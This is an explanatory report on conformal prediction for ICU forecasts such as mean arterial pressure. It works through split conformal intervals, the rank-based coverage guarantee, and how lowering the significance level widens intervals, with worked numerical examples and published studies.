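# Conformal prediction in high-stakes clinical prediction: how the significance level trades coverage against interval width

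## Coverage, width and significance level in clinical prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's forecast into a range of values, or a list of possible outcomes, that contains the true outcome at a rate the user chooses in advance. It works with any forecasting model, including a black-box neural network, and needs only a weak assumption about the data. The user sets the significance level (α), the share of cases in which the range may miss the true outcome. A smaller α means fewer misses but wider ranges. In medicine, width matters as much as misses, because a doctor can do little with a blood-pressure forecast that runs from dangerously low to normal.

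Early-warning systems in intensive care units (ICUs) use the monitor and laboratory measurements in a patient's record to estimate what will happen over the next minutes, hours or days, so that staff can step in early. Some systems forecast future measurements. *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU* (He and Chiang, 2025) presents a single model for several vital signs, and *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) forecasts vital signs together with laboratory results. Other systems predict a yes-or-no event, usually as a probability. For example, *MultiCardioNet* predicts early cardiovascular deterioration from data that include the first 24 hours of heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure.

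### A forecast of 72 mmHg

Suppose a model forecasts that a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, will be 72 mmHg in one hour. ICU teams commonly try to keep this pressure at 65 mmHg or above, since below that the organs may receive too little blood, so a forecast of 72 alone gives no reason to act. But the forecast doesn't show how large the model's errors usually are. If they are usually within 2 mmHg, the clinician can turn to another patient, but if they are often as large as 15 mmHg, this patient's pressure may well be 60 within the hour.

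Misses are likely because vital signs are noisy and change fast, as Xu and colleagues note. The model may also lack information that the nurse has. The benchmark study *Short-term vital parameter forecasting in the intensive care unit* gave its models only vital signs, from patients who had undergone heart and chest surgery. It lists as a limitation that such models may forecast a trend that a drug caused. For example, blood pressure that has risen for two hours because someone raised the dose of a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels) may not keep rising.

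Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* that almost all studies of vital-sign forecasting report only the average size of the error, so clinicians cannot tell whether a forecast abnormality is a real warning or noise in the model. Their experiments include forecasting mean arterial pressure one, two and three hours ahead from the previous five hours. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare most medical machine learning to a hurricane forecast that gives the single most likely point of landfall but leaves out the cone around it, which officials need to plan an evacuation.

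### The terms, for this patient

The system could also print "64 to 80 mmHg" beside the 72. (All figures for this patient are invented for illustration.) This is a *prediction interval*, a range of values for one patient's future measurement. Its *width* is the distance between its ends, here 16 mmHg.

When the outcome is a category, the method gives a *prediction set* instead of an interval. The set lists the outcomes that the method has not ruled out. If the system predicts whether the pressure will drop below 65 within the hour, the set may contain "yes", "no" or both, and the case is undecided if it contains both. With more than two categories, the set works like a short list of diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a set {B, D}, which leaves two candidate diseases.

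The *significance level* α is the share of cases in which the interval or set may miss the true outcome, and 1 − α is the confidence level. If the interval of 64 to 80 has an α of 0.05, the value Wang and colleagues use, its confidence level is 95%. The user picks α before seeing any new patient.

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true outcome. A hospital could check it by collecting 1,000 forecasts and counting how often the pressure measured an hour later fell inside the interval. About 950 hits would match the 95% target. The same count works for events such as death. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, a study of death from sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to infection), the prediction sets at 90% confidence missed the true outcome for 438 of 4,187 patients. That is 10.5%, close to the permitted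 10%, though 29.4% of the patients got a set containing both death and survival.

A method can achieve high coverage just by producing wide intervals. An interval from 0 to 300 mmHg, for example, would never miss a patient's blood pressure. Wang and colleagues therefore score coverage and width together, and when two methods have equal coverage, they prefer the one with narrower intervals. They also divide the width by the range of the vital sign, so that intervals for heart rate and blood pressure can be compared fairly.

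The basic 95% guarantee concerns *marginal coverage*, which is coverage averaged over all patients and over random draws of the data used to set the interval width. If 80% of the patients in an ICU were stable and their intervals contained the true value 98% of the time, while the other 20% were in shock and theirs did so 83% of the time, overall coverage would be 95%, but the patients in most danger would get much less. Kompa and colleagues liken this to the difference between the average five-year survival for a cancer and the survival chance of one particular patient with it. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* states that the disease is B or D "with 95% probability", but this wording needs some care because the 95% describes the procedure over many patients.

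The margin of 8 mmHg on either side of 72 comes from a *calibration set* of patients with known outcomes whom the developers kept out of the model's training. The model's errors on these patients determine the width of the interval. Using errors on the training patients would make the intervals too narrow, because a model tends to fit those patients better than new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give 500 cases as an example of a moderate calibration set.

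Past errors are a fair guide to a new patient only if the calibration patients and the new patient are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. If someone shuffled their records, nothing in the data would hint at which patient was new. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that this assumption is weaker than the usual one of independent draws from one distribution. For example, random draws without replacement from a fixed list of patients are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw affects the next. Exchangeability puts no condition on the model. If the model is badly wrong, the intervals come out wide, but coverage still holds.

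Exchangeability can easily fail in a hospital. If the unit calibrated its system on patients recovering from planned surgery and then began to admit trauma cases, the old errors would be of little use for estimating the system's errors on the new patients. Wang and colleagues list sensor drift, changes in the mix of patients and irregular sampling as common at the bedside.

### A patient's outcome and a patient's risk

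An interval for this patient's pressure in an hour is easy to confuse with an interval for the average pressure of similar patients. The average is fixed, so a *confidence interval* for it shrinks as researchers collect more data. One patient's pressure also varies around that average, and this variation remains however many other patients researchers study.

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Take n past patients who looked just like this one, with an average pressure of 72 mmHg an hour later and a standard deviation of 4 mmHg in a bell-shaped spread. With s for the standard deviation and t for a multiplier close to 2, the 95% intervals are

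- for the average: 72 ± t · s · √(1/n)
- for the next patient: 72 ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

With 100 past patients, the margin is about 0.8 mmHg for the average and 8 mmHg for the next patient. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.08 mmHg for the average but only to 7.8 mmHg for the next patient. The "1" under the root represents the patient's own scatter, which remains however large n is. Kompa and colleagues give the linear regression version of the second formula, which adds a term that grows as a patient's features move away from those in the training data. New information about each patient, such as current drug doses, can reduce the scatter, since some of the variation the model leaves unexplained may have a known cause.

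For events, the same distinction is between the outcome and the risk. A predicted risk describes a group. As *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* explains, an estimate of 11% for cardiovascular disease within ten years means that about 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop it. That estimate is itself uncertain. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a heart-disease model on resampled data and compared two patients with average predicted risks of 55% and 65%. The predictions varied about twice as much for one patient as for the other, with standard deviations of 15.3 and 7.6 percentage points. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that developers should report this uncertainty, which most do not, and that many models give unstable risk estimates because they are developed with too little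 data.

More data reduces that instability but doesn't settle what will happen to an individual patient. For a group of n patients with identical features, a standard bound gives a 95% margin of √(ln(40)/(2n)) around the observed event rate, which is about 14 percentage points for 100 patients and 1.4 for 10,000. Even if researchers knew that the risk of a pressure drop in such a group was exactly 30%, neither "yes" nor "no" would be right for 95% of the patients. A prediction set can therefore add information to a risk estimate. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, found that about a fifth of its cohort had a low predicted risk with low confidence, and that events were substantially more common among them than among low-risk patients with high confidence.

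The narrow interval for the average depends on assumptions, whereas conformal prediction is attractive because it needs so few. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when patient features vary continuously, any interval guaranteed to contain the average for every possible distribution of the data must also contain the outcome itself at the same rate, so it can be no narrower than a prediction interval. Because no two patients share exactly the same age, lactate and pressure trace, the data never show two outcomes for the same features and cannot separate a patient's average from the one result that occurred. Researchers can get a narrower interval by assuming that similar patients have similar averages. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to build a confidence interval for the average outcome at fixed features, and the interval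 narrows as the data with known outcomes grow.

*Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* calls its conformal ranges for a person's blood pressure "confidence intervals", though they are prediction intervals in the sense used here. Because such names can mislead, anyone auditing a system should ask what quantity the range is meant to contain. A range of 71 to 73 for an average and a range of 64 to 80 for an individual outcome can both be labeled 95%, but only the wider one shows the clinician that this patient may fall below 65.

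### Origins, and the name "significance level"

The method began with *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik on support-vector machines, which classify objects by drawing a boundary between two groups. These machines worked well but gave no usable measure of confidence in a single prediction. The researchers added one and tested it on handwritten digits, separating 2s from 7s. Typical confidences were 90% to 95%. Their new classifier made 5 errors on 100 test digits, against 1 for the ordinary machine, so they proposed keeping the ordinary machine's predictions and adding the confidence figures to them.

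Early versions of conformal prediction had to redo their calculations from scratch for every new case, which would be impractical for a large model forecasting every few minutes. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues avoided this by training the model once on part of the data and using the rest as a calibration set. This method, called split conformal prediction, is now the most widely used version.

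The 2002 paper also calls the permitted error rate the "significance level", a term that clinicians know from drug trials. In a trial, a significance level of 0.05 limits how often a useless treatment will appear to work, whereas in conformal prediction it limits how often the interval misses the true outcome. The term still fits because Papadopoulos and colleagues run a statistical test on each candidate outcome. A pressure of 60 mmHg, for example, stays in the interval unless it would make the forecast error unusually large compared with the errors on the calibration patients.

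Both meanings of "significance level" can be relevant in one paper. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* uses conformal prediction to help choose patients for trials, and describes the significance level as "the tolerated error rate". It sets the confidence level at 85% for patients who will recover and 75% for those who will die quickly or stay ill, giving significance levels of 0.15 and 0.25. A drug trial that declared success at 0.25 would persuade few people, but as an error rate for predictions, 0.25 reflects how many misses users are willing to accept. Similarly, an interval at α = 0.01 is wider than one at 0.05, not "more significant".

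### The trade-off

With the model and the calibration set fixed, lowering α can only widen the interval or leave it unchanged. For the patient with a forecast of 72 mmHg, the interval might run from 67 to 77 at α = 0.20, from 64 to 80 at 0.05 and from 62 to 82 at 0.01. At 0.20 the whole interval lies above 65, so the clinician may feel free to wait, but one such interval in five will miss the true pressure. At 0.05 only one in twenty will miss, but the interval now includes pressures that would need treatment. How much the interval widens as α falls depends on the model. When Papadopoulos and colleagues predicted house prices between $5,000 and $50,000, one version of their model gave median widths of $9,600, $12,600 and $16,100 at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence. Another version gave $9,900 at 90% but $29,400 at 99%, which is more than half the range of prices in the data.

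## Building an interval from held-out patients

Split conformal prediction is short enough to carry out by hand:

1. Choose α.
2. Divide the patients at random into a training set and a calibration set. Call the number of calibration patients n.
3. Train the model on the training set, then stop changing it.
4. Forecast the outcome of each calibration patient and compute a *nonconformity score*, a number that is larger when the true outcome fits the forecast less well. For blood pressure, the simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the measured pressure.
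5. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number". This score is the *conformal threshold*.
6. For a new patient, make a forecast, then subtract the threshold to get the lower end of the interval and add it to get the upper end.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients with one forecast each, and the absolute errors (invented, in mmHg) are

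0.6, 1.1, 1.7, 2.2, 2.8, 3.3, 3.9, 4.4, 5.0, 5.6, 6.3, 7.1, 7.8, 8.5, 9.4, 11, 13, 16, 24.

With α = 0.10 the rank is (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 16 mmHg. A patient with a forecast of 72 mmHg therefore gets an interval from 56 to 88. That interval reaches well below 65, so the clinician can't rule out a dangerous drop. A patient with a forecast of 95 gets an interval from 79 to 111. With this score every interval is 32 mmHg wide, whether the patient is stable or in shock.

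Each patient supplies only one forecast here because errors on the same patient tend to resemble each other. As a result, 500 errors from 19 patients are not exchangeable with an error on a new patient.

Holding patients back leaves the model fewer to learn from, so it may forecast less well. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) divide the data into equal halves, though they note that a larger training share can help when the model is complex. The older version of the method, *full* conformal prediction, avoids the split. It adds the new patient to the training data with a guessed pressure, say 60, retrains the model, and checks whether the error on the guess is unusually large compared with the other errors. It then repeats this for every other possible pressure. This uses all the data both to train the model and to measure its errors,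 and typically gives shorter intervals, but the model must be retrained for each guess.

Another random split of the same records would also give a somewhat different threshold. Lei and colleagues considered combining N splits by computing each interval at a significance level of α/N and keeping only the overlap. They proved that, under fairly general conditions and with enough data, the overlap is wider than the interval from a single split, and they recommend a single split. A team that tried many splits and kept the narrowest interval would lose the coverage guarantee, because it would have picked its calibration patients for their small errors.

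### The rank argument

The 90% guarantee comes from a counting argument. Call the forecast error on the new patient the 20th error. It is unknown until a nurse reads the pressure an hour after the forecast. Suppose for now that no two errors are equal.

If the new patient and the 19 calibration patients are exchangeable, then so are their 20 errors, because the same unchanged model made every forecast. The new patient's error therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of taking each rank, from smallest to largest.

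The interval contains the true pressure if the new error is at most 16, the 18th smallest calibration error. The new error is above 16 exactly when at least 18 calibration errors are smaller than it, which means it ranks 19th or 20th among all 20 errors. The interval misses only for those two ranks, and their combined probability is 2/20, or 10%.

The same count works for any n and α:

P(the interval contains the true outcome) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1)

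Rounding up never lowers a number, so this is at least 1 − α. Rounding up also adds less than 1 to the numerator, so it is below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Together these give the two-sided bound:

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the true outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

With 19 held-out patients and α = 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18, and coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With 20 patients, 21 × 0.90 = 18.9 rounds up to a rank of 19, and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. With 500 patients, the rank is 451 and coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

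Lei and colleagues credit the lower bound to Vovk and present the upper bound as new. The upper bound matters because even an interval from 0 to 300 mmHg satisfies the lower one. The upper bound keeps a conformal interval's coverage from exceeding 1 − α by more than 1/(n+1), but it doesn't limit the interval's width.

Ties between errors change only the upper bound on coverage. If staff record pressure in whole mmHg and the model rounds its forecasts too, many errors will be equal. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a tenth of all patients have an error of exactly 5. The interval includes all of them, so coverage can go well past the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the excess is at most 1/(n+1) plus the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest breaking the ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

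### Why a bad model still gets its coverage

The rank argument holds even if the forecasts are bad. Suppose a software fault makes the model forecast 0 mmHg for everyone. Each error then equals the patient's actual pressure. If the 18th smallest of the 19 pressures is 104, every new patient gets an interval from −104 to 104. The 90% coverage guarantee still holds, but the interval is useless.

In *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, the first book on conformal prediction, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) call a predictor *valid* if it misses no more often than α allows, and *efficient* if its intervals or sets are small. Conformal prediction is valid for any model, but its efficiency depends on the model and the score. Lei and colleagues make the same point about intervals. A more accurate model makes smaller errors on the calibration patients, and the threshold is one of those errors,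 so the intervals are narrower.

Vovk and colleagues also checked validity on 9,298 images of handwritten digits. Their predictor compared each new digit with its nearest neighbor among the earlier ones, and its error rates were close to the permitted 1%, 5% and 20%. But they had shuffled the images first, which makes the data exchangeable. A hospital can't shuffle the order in which patients reach its ICU, so it can't assume that its error rates will also match the permitted ones.

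The argument requires that the developers finalize the model and the score without using the calibration patients. If they look at the 19 errors, notice that the model does badly on patients who have had surgery, and retune it until those errors shrink, the errors on new patients will usually be larger than the ones used to set the threshold. A team that retunes the model needs fresh calibration patients afterwards.

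The training patients, by contrast, can come from anywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the calibration patients and the new patient only need to be exchangeable with each other given the training data. A hospital could use its own recent patients to calibrate a model that another hospital trained years ago. If the model transfers badly, the hospital will see wider intervals.

Extra steps after calibration can also weaken the guarantee. In *Conformalized Super Learner*, Wu, Leisen and colleagues (2026) compute a conformal interval from each of several models and keep the values that win a weighted majority vote. They apply the method to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Each model's interval has guaranteed coverage of 1 − α, but the split version of the combination guarantees only 1 − 2α, or 80% at α = 0.10, unless a single model holds more than half the weight. The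 combined intervals reached valid coverage in their simulations, so the loss may be small in practice.

### Why the formula uses n + 1

A simpler rule would pick the smallest threshold that covers 90% of the calibration patients. With 19 patients, it gives the same threshold as the conformal rule, because 90% of 19 is 17.1, which rounds up to 18. If we add a 20th patient with an error of 10 mmHg, the simpler rule takes the 18th smallest of the 20 errors, which is 13 mmHg. Exactly 90% of the calibration patients have errors of 13 mmHg or less, but by the rank argument a new patient has only an 18/21 chance, or 85.7%, of an error that small. The conformal rule takes the 19th smallest error, which is 16 mmHg, and raises that chance to 19/21, or 90.5%.

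The simple rule falls short because it fits the threshold to the calibration patients, and the new patient is not one of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues rewrite the conformal rule in a way that makes the remedy plain. It is the smallest threshold for which

(number of calibration patients missed + 1)/(n+1) ≤ α

The "+ 1" in the numerator counts the new patient as a miss in advance. With n = 20 calibration patients and α = 0.10, one miss is acceptable because it gives 2/21, or 9.5%, but two misses give 3/21, or 14.3%, which is too high. This is equivalent to requiring an error rate of at most α − (1−α)/n, or 5.5%, on the calibration patients alone.

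The correction matters less as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 patients, the simple rule covers 900/1,001 of new ones, or 89.9%, which is too close to 90% for an auditor to notice the difference. With only 8 patients, the rank is ⌈9 × 0.90⌉ = 9, and there is no ninth error. Even a threshold that missed none of the 8 would have a miss rate of 1/9, or 11.1%, when the new patient counts as a miss, which exceeds the 10% allowed. Lei and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in this case, so the interval contains every possible pressure. Software that returns the largest error instead, without warning, produces a finite interval that lacks its stated coverage.

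### Testing each possible pressure

The interval of 56 to 88 also comes from running the statistical test behind the name "significance level" on each possible pressure. Take 60 mmHg as the candidate. If the pressure does turn out to be 60, the forecast of 72 will have been wrong by 12. Three of the 19 calibration errors are at least that large (13, 16 and 24). The *conformal p-value* of a candidate is

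p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's)/(n+1)

The p-value for 60 mmHg is (1 + 3)/20 = 0.20. The 1 counts the new patient, whose score is always at least as large as itself. The interval consists of every candidate value with a p-value above α.

| Candidate pressure (mmHg) | Forecast error it implies | Calibration errors at least as large | p-value | In the interval at α = 0.10? |
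|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 19 | 1.00 | yes |
| 65 | 7 | 8 | 0.45 | yes |
| 60 | 12 | 3 | 0.20 | yes |
| 56 | 16 | 2 | 0.15 | yes |
| 55 | 17 | 1 | 0.10 | no |
| 45 | 27 | 0 | 0.05 | no |

The cut-off falls just below 56, as it did with the threshold. The two methods always agree, because a p-value of α or less means that at least (n+1)(1−α) calibration scores are smaller than the candidate's. In the example, at least 18 of the 19 scores must be smaller, which happens exactly when the candidate's error exceeds the 18th smallest.

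Each row of the table is a hypothesis test of one candidate pressure, and only one candidate will prove true. The interval misses the true pressure only if the test rejects it, so limiting false rejections also limits misses.

The p-value of 0.20 for 60 mmHg means that if the pressure turned out to be 60, the new patient's error would be among the four largest of the 20 errors. It is not the probability that the pressure will be 60, or that it will be 60 or lower. A display that showed these p-values to clinicians would need to make that clear, since 0.45 beside "65 mmHg" looks like a probability.

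*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) states the hypothesis as the exchangeability of the 19 calibration records and a new record with a pressure of 60. Statisticians often state it as "the pressure will be 60". Both versions give the same interval, but the exchangeability version helps with monitoring a system. If pressures that really occurred keep getting very small p-values, the new patients probably no longer resemble the calibration patients.

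Their approach also lets them use classical results on the most powerful test at a given error rate. They prove that, among all methods valid for every exchangeable distribution, the one with the smallest sets on average is a conformal method. Its score is the inverse of the true probability density of the outcome given the patient's features, so outcomes that are rare for such a patient score high. Nobody knows that density in practice, but the result implies that a team unhappy with its intervals should look for a better model or score, since no other method with the same guarantee can produce smaller sets on average than the best conformal method.

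### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, so it does not give the patient with the forecast of 72 a 90% chance of ending up between 56 and 88. If her pressure is swinging widely because of a bleed, her own chance may be far lower. Lei and colleagues warn against confusing marginal coverage with coverage for a particular patient. They note that intervals of finite length cannot guarantee 90% for every possible combination of features without assumptions about the model and the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the results that establish this. No calibration patient matches her exactly, so errors on patients just like her could be enormous without affecting any of the 19 numbers.

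A hospital's prediction intervals could have 90% coverage overall but far less in the trauma ward. Setting a separate threshold for each patient group can fix this, provided the hospital knows in advance which group each patient belongs to.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital uses only one. If its 19 patients happened to be unusually easy to forecast, then 16 mmHg is too small, and coverage can stay below 90% for months, until someone recalibrates, even though the procedure was followed correctly. Large calibration sets make big shortfalls unlikely. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) distinguishes eight senses in which coverage could hold under a condition, such as a given calibration set or a given outcome class. It finds that split conformal prediction needs no modification for coverage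 given the calibration set, but does for the others.

The interval limits how often misses happen, but not how large they are. The threshold in the example would still be 16 if the largest calibration error had been 60 mmHg instead of 24. A patient outside the interval may have a pressure of 55, just under the lower end, or 35, which is an emergency. Each counts as one miss, so an auditor should list the sizes of the misses as well as their number.

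## How the significance level sets the width

The calibration step is the only part of split conformal prediction that uses α. The forecasts, the errors on the calibration patients and the order of those errors are the same whichever error rate a hospital permits. α only decides which error in the sorted list becomes the threshold. For the 19 calibration patients the rank is ⌈20 × (1 − α)⌉, which gives these intervals for the patient with a forecast of 72 mmHg:

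| α | Rank | Threshold (mmHg) | Interval (mmHg) | Width (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.6 | 66.4 to 77.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 11 | 61 to 83 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 16 | 56 to 88 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 24 | 48 to 96 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 20 | infinite | every pressure | infinite |

Lowering α raises 1 − α, so the rank rises or stays the same. Because the errors are in ascending order, the threshold also rises or stays the same. Each interval in the table therefore contains the one above it, a property statisticians call *nestedness*.

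The p-values lead to the same result. They don't depend on α, which is only the cut-off, so lowering α can add candidate pressures to the interval but never remove one. The p-value of 65 mmHg was 0.45, so the hospital would have to accept misses in 45% of cases before this patient's interval excluded 65.

*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, requires a confidence predictor's sets to be nested, so that the 95% set contains the 90% one. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) proves that every conformal set has an equivalent nested form. Both results assume the same score at every α. Conformalized quantile regression, a popular variant, estimates a low and a high percentile of each patient's outcome, then moves both by a conformal threshold. If a team trains new percentile models for each α, the scores change, which breaks the assumption,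 and the 95% interval may not contain the 90% one.

A small calibration set also limits which significance levels are effectively available. With 19 patients, the rank changes only when α crosses a multiple of 0.05. A hospital that asks for α = 0.07 gets rank 19 and an interval 48 mmHg wide, the same as at α = 0.05. The interval is mildly over-conservative because it gives 95% coverage when the hospital wanted 93%.

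Anyone setting α in software should check whether it means the significance level or the target coverage. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) describes an R package in which α is the target coverage, so an α of 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 in this report.

### What each extra point of coverage costs

In the table, lowering α from 0.50 to 0.20 adds 10.8 mmHg of width for 30 percentage points of coverage, or 0.36 mmHg per point. Each point of coverage adds 1 mmHg between α = 0.20 and 0.10, and 3.2 mmHg between 0.10 and 0.05. The width added per point rises because the errors are farther apart toward the end of the list.

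Let F(t) be the share of patients whose absolute error is at most t. An interval that extends t on either side of the forecast has coverage F(t). To get coverage of exactly 1 − α, t must equal F⁻¹(1 − α), the error size that a share 1 − α of patients do not exceed. The width is twice that:

W = 2F⁻¹(1 − α)

Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, show that for a given model this is the shortest interval of constant width with the required coverage, and that split conformal prediction estimates it from the calibration errors. Their bound on the extra width from estimation implies that, with 1,000 independent calibration patients and α = 0.10, the conformal interval has a 95% chance of being no wider than the ideal interval for 94.4% coverage. For normally distributed errors, that limit is about 16% wider than the ideal 90% interval.

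To find how fast the width changes with α, write the relation as F(W/2) = 1 − α and differentiate both sides with respect to α. With f for the density of the absolute errors, this gives f(W/2) · ½ · dW/dα = −1, so

dW/dα = −2 / f(F⁻¹(1 − α))

The minus sign means that the interval widens as α falls. The density f measures how many patients have errors close to the current threshold. Suppose 2% of patients have errors within 1 mmHg above the threshold. Raising the threshold by 1 mmHg then adds 2 points of coverage and 2 mmHg of width, or 1 mmHg per point. If only 0.2% of patients have errors in that range, the same change adds 0.2 points of coverage, or 10 mmHg of width per point. Because large errors are rare, each added point of coverage widens the interval most at the high coverage levels that safety-minded users are most likely to request.

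### Error shapes and the ICU

How much the interval widens as α falls depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are Gaussian, the thresholds for 90%, 99% and 99.9% coverage are 1.645, 2.576 and 3.291 standard deviations. The interval is then 1.57 times as wide at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.10, and twice as wide at α = 0.001.

Laplace errors have a sharper peak and longer tails. The share of them larger than t is e^(−t/b), where b is the average size of the error. Setting that share equal to α gives t = b · ln(1/α), so

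W = 2b · ln(1/α)

Every tenfold cut in α now widens the interval by the same amount, about 4.6b. The width doubles from α = 0.10 to 0.01 and triples from 0.10 to 0.001.

Some errors have heavier tails still. For a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, each tenfold cut in α eventually multiplies the width by about 1.8 instead of adding a fixed amount. The next table starts all three shapes from a 90% interval of 32 mmHg:

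| Shape of the errors | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32 | 38 | 50 | 64 |
| Laplace | 32 | 42 | 64 | 96 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 32 | 42 | 69 | 129 |

At 95% the three widths differ by only 4 mmHg, but at 99.9% the widest is twice the narrowest. A team that has measured its widths at 90% and 95% therefore can't tell from them how wide its intervals would be at 99.9%. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two house-price models that differed in this way. Between 90% and 99% confidence, one model's intervals widened 1.7-fold, close to the Gaussian figure, and the other's widened 3-fold, more than the Laplace figure.

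ICU prediction errors are likely to have heavy tails because some patients are much harder to forecast than others. Suppose the errors are Gaussian within each group, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for the 90% of patients who are stable and 20 mmHg for the 10% who are deteriorating. Pooling these errors gives an interval width of about 20 mmHg at α = 0.10, 29 at 0.05, 66 at 0.01 and 103 at 0.001. The width grows 3.3-fold from α = 0.10 to 0.01, compared with 1.57-fold for either group alone. At α = 0.01, the deteriorating patients almost entirely determine the threshold, so the stable patients also get intervals 66 mmHg wide.

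The groups differ for clinical reasons. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* points out that although ICU patients mostly lie still, their illness and treatment keep changing their arterial pressure. A bleed or a new drug can move the pressure by tens of mmHg within minutes, and a model that extends the recent trend will be wrong by about that much.

Faulty readings make the tail longer. When a nurse flushes an arterial line or draws blood from it, the monitor can record a pressure that the patient never had. If 2% of the recorded values are faulty and nobody removes them, at least half of them must fall inside the intervals at α = 0.01. The width then reflects the monitoring equipment more than the patients. Cleaning the calibration data narrows the intervals, but the coverage then applies only to readings that would pass the same cleaning.

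In *Degrees of uncertainty*, Strickland, Ghisoni and colleagues (2025) predicted core body temperature from wearable sensors on firefighters, miners, racing drivers and others who work in heat. The prediction errors were not Gaussian and were larger when the predicted temperature was above 38 °C, where an accurate forecast matters most.

### The smallest usable α

With 19 patients, the interval at α = 0.01 is infinite because there is no 20th error. A finite threshold needs a rank of at most n:

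⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉ ≤ n

Since n is a whole number, this holds exactly when (n+1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

α ≥ 1/(n+1)

A finite interval needs at least 19 calibration patients for α = 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With only that many patients, the threshold is the largest calibration error, so one patient's error sets the width of every interval. If the largest of the 19 errors had been 60 mmHg instead of 24, the interval at α = 0.05 would run from 12 to 132 mmHg. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) warn in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the threshold can vary enormously from one calibration set to another when α is only slightly above the smallest value that gives a finite interval.

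Below the limit, any finite interval has to extrapolate beyond the largest error seen, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, and the usual conformal guarantee doesn't cover that. Pasche and colleagues extrapolate with a formula from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events. They take a level u that 5% of the calibration errors exceed, fit a curve to the errors above it, and estimate the threshold for a smaller α as

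u + (σ/ξ) · [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1]

Here σ is the scale of the errors above u, and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. When ξ is close to 0, the threshold grows with the logarithm of 1/α, as it does for Laplace errors. When ξ is positive, it grows as a power of 1/α.

The threshold depends heavily on ξ. If a team has 1,000 calibration patients, u = 20 mmHg and σ = 6 mmHg, and a regulator demands α = 0.0001, the ordinary method would need 9,999 patients. The threshold is 57 mmHg with ξ close to 0, and 109 mmHg with ξ = 0.25, the value for a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom. The team must estimate ξ from only the 50 patients with errors above u. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the single best estimate.

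In their simulations, with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and α from 0.001 down to 0.00001, the cautious version reached the target coverage in almost every scenario with heavy-tailed errors. When the errors were Gaussian, its coverage exceeded the target. For daily flow in the river Aare at Bern, the ordinary method gave infinite intervals at the two highest confidence levels, while their method gave finite ones. Their method requires an assumption about the tail, which a hospital with 50 large errors can barely check. An ICU with a few hundred calibration patients would do better to report the smallest α that its data support.

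### Measured widths in clinical studies

Few clinical studies report interval width at more than one significance level. One that does, on hospital staffing, is *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts hourly arrivals at an emergency department in Madinah, Saudi Arabia. It puts conformal intervals around a linear model's forecasts, using two weeks of data for calibration and the following two weeks (336 hours) for testing.

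The 90% interval was 15.5 patients wide on average and contained the true count in 91.4% of hours. The 95% interval was 17.8 patients wide and contained it in 94.0%. The width grew 1.15-fold, slightly less than the 1.19-fold increase expected with Gaussian errors, so there is no sign of a heavy tail at these levels. Hourly counts at one department can't change as much as blood pressure can, and the largest count in 11 months was 36.

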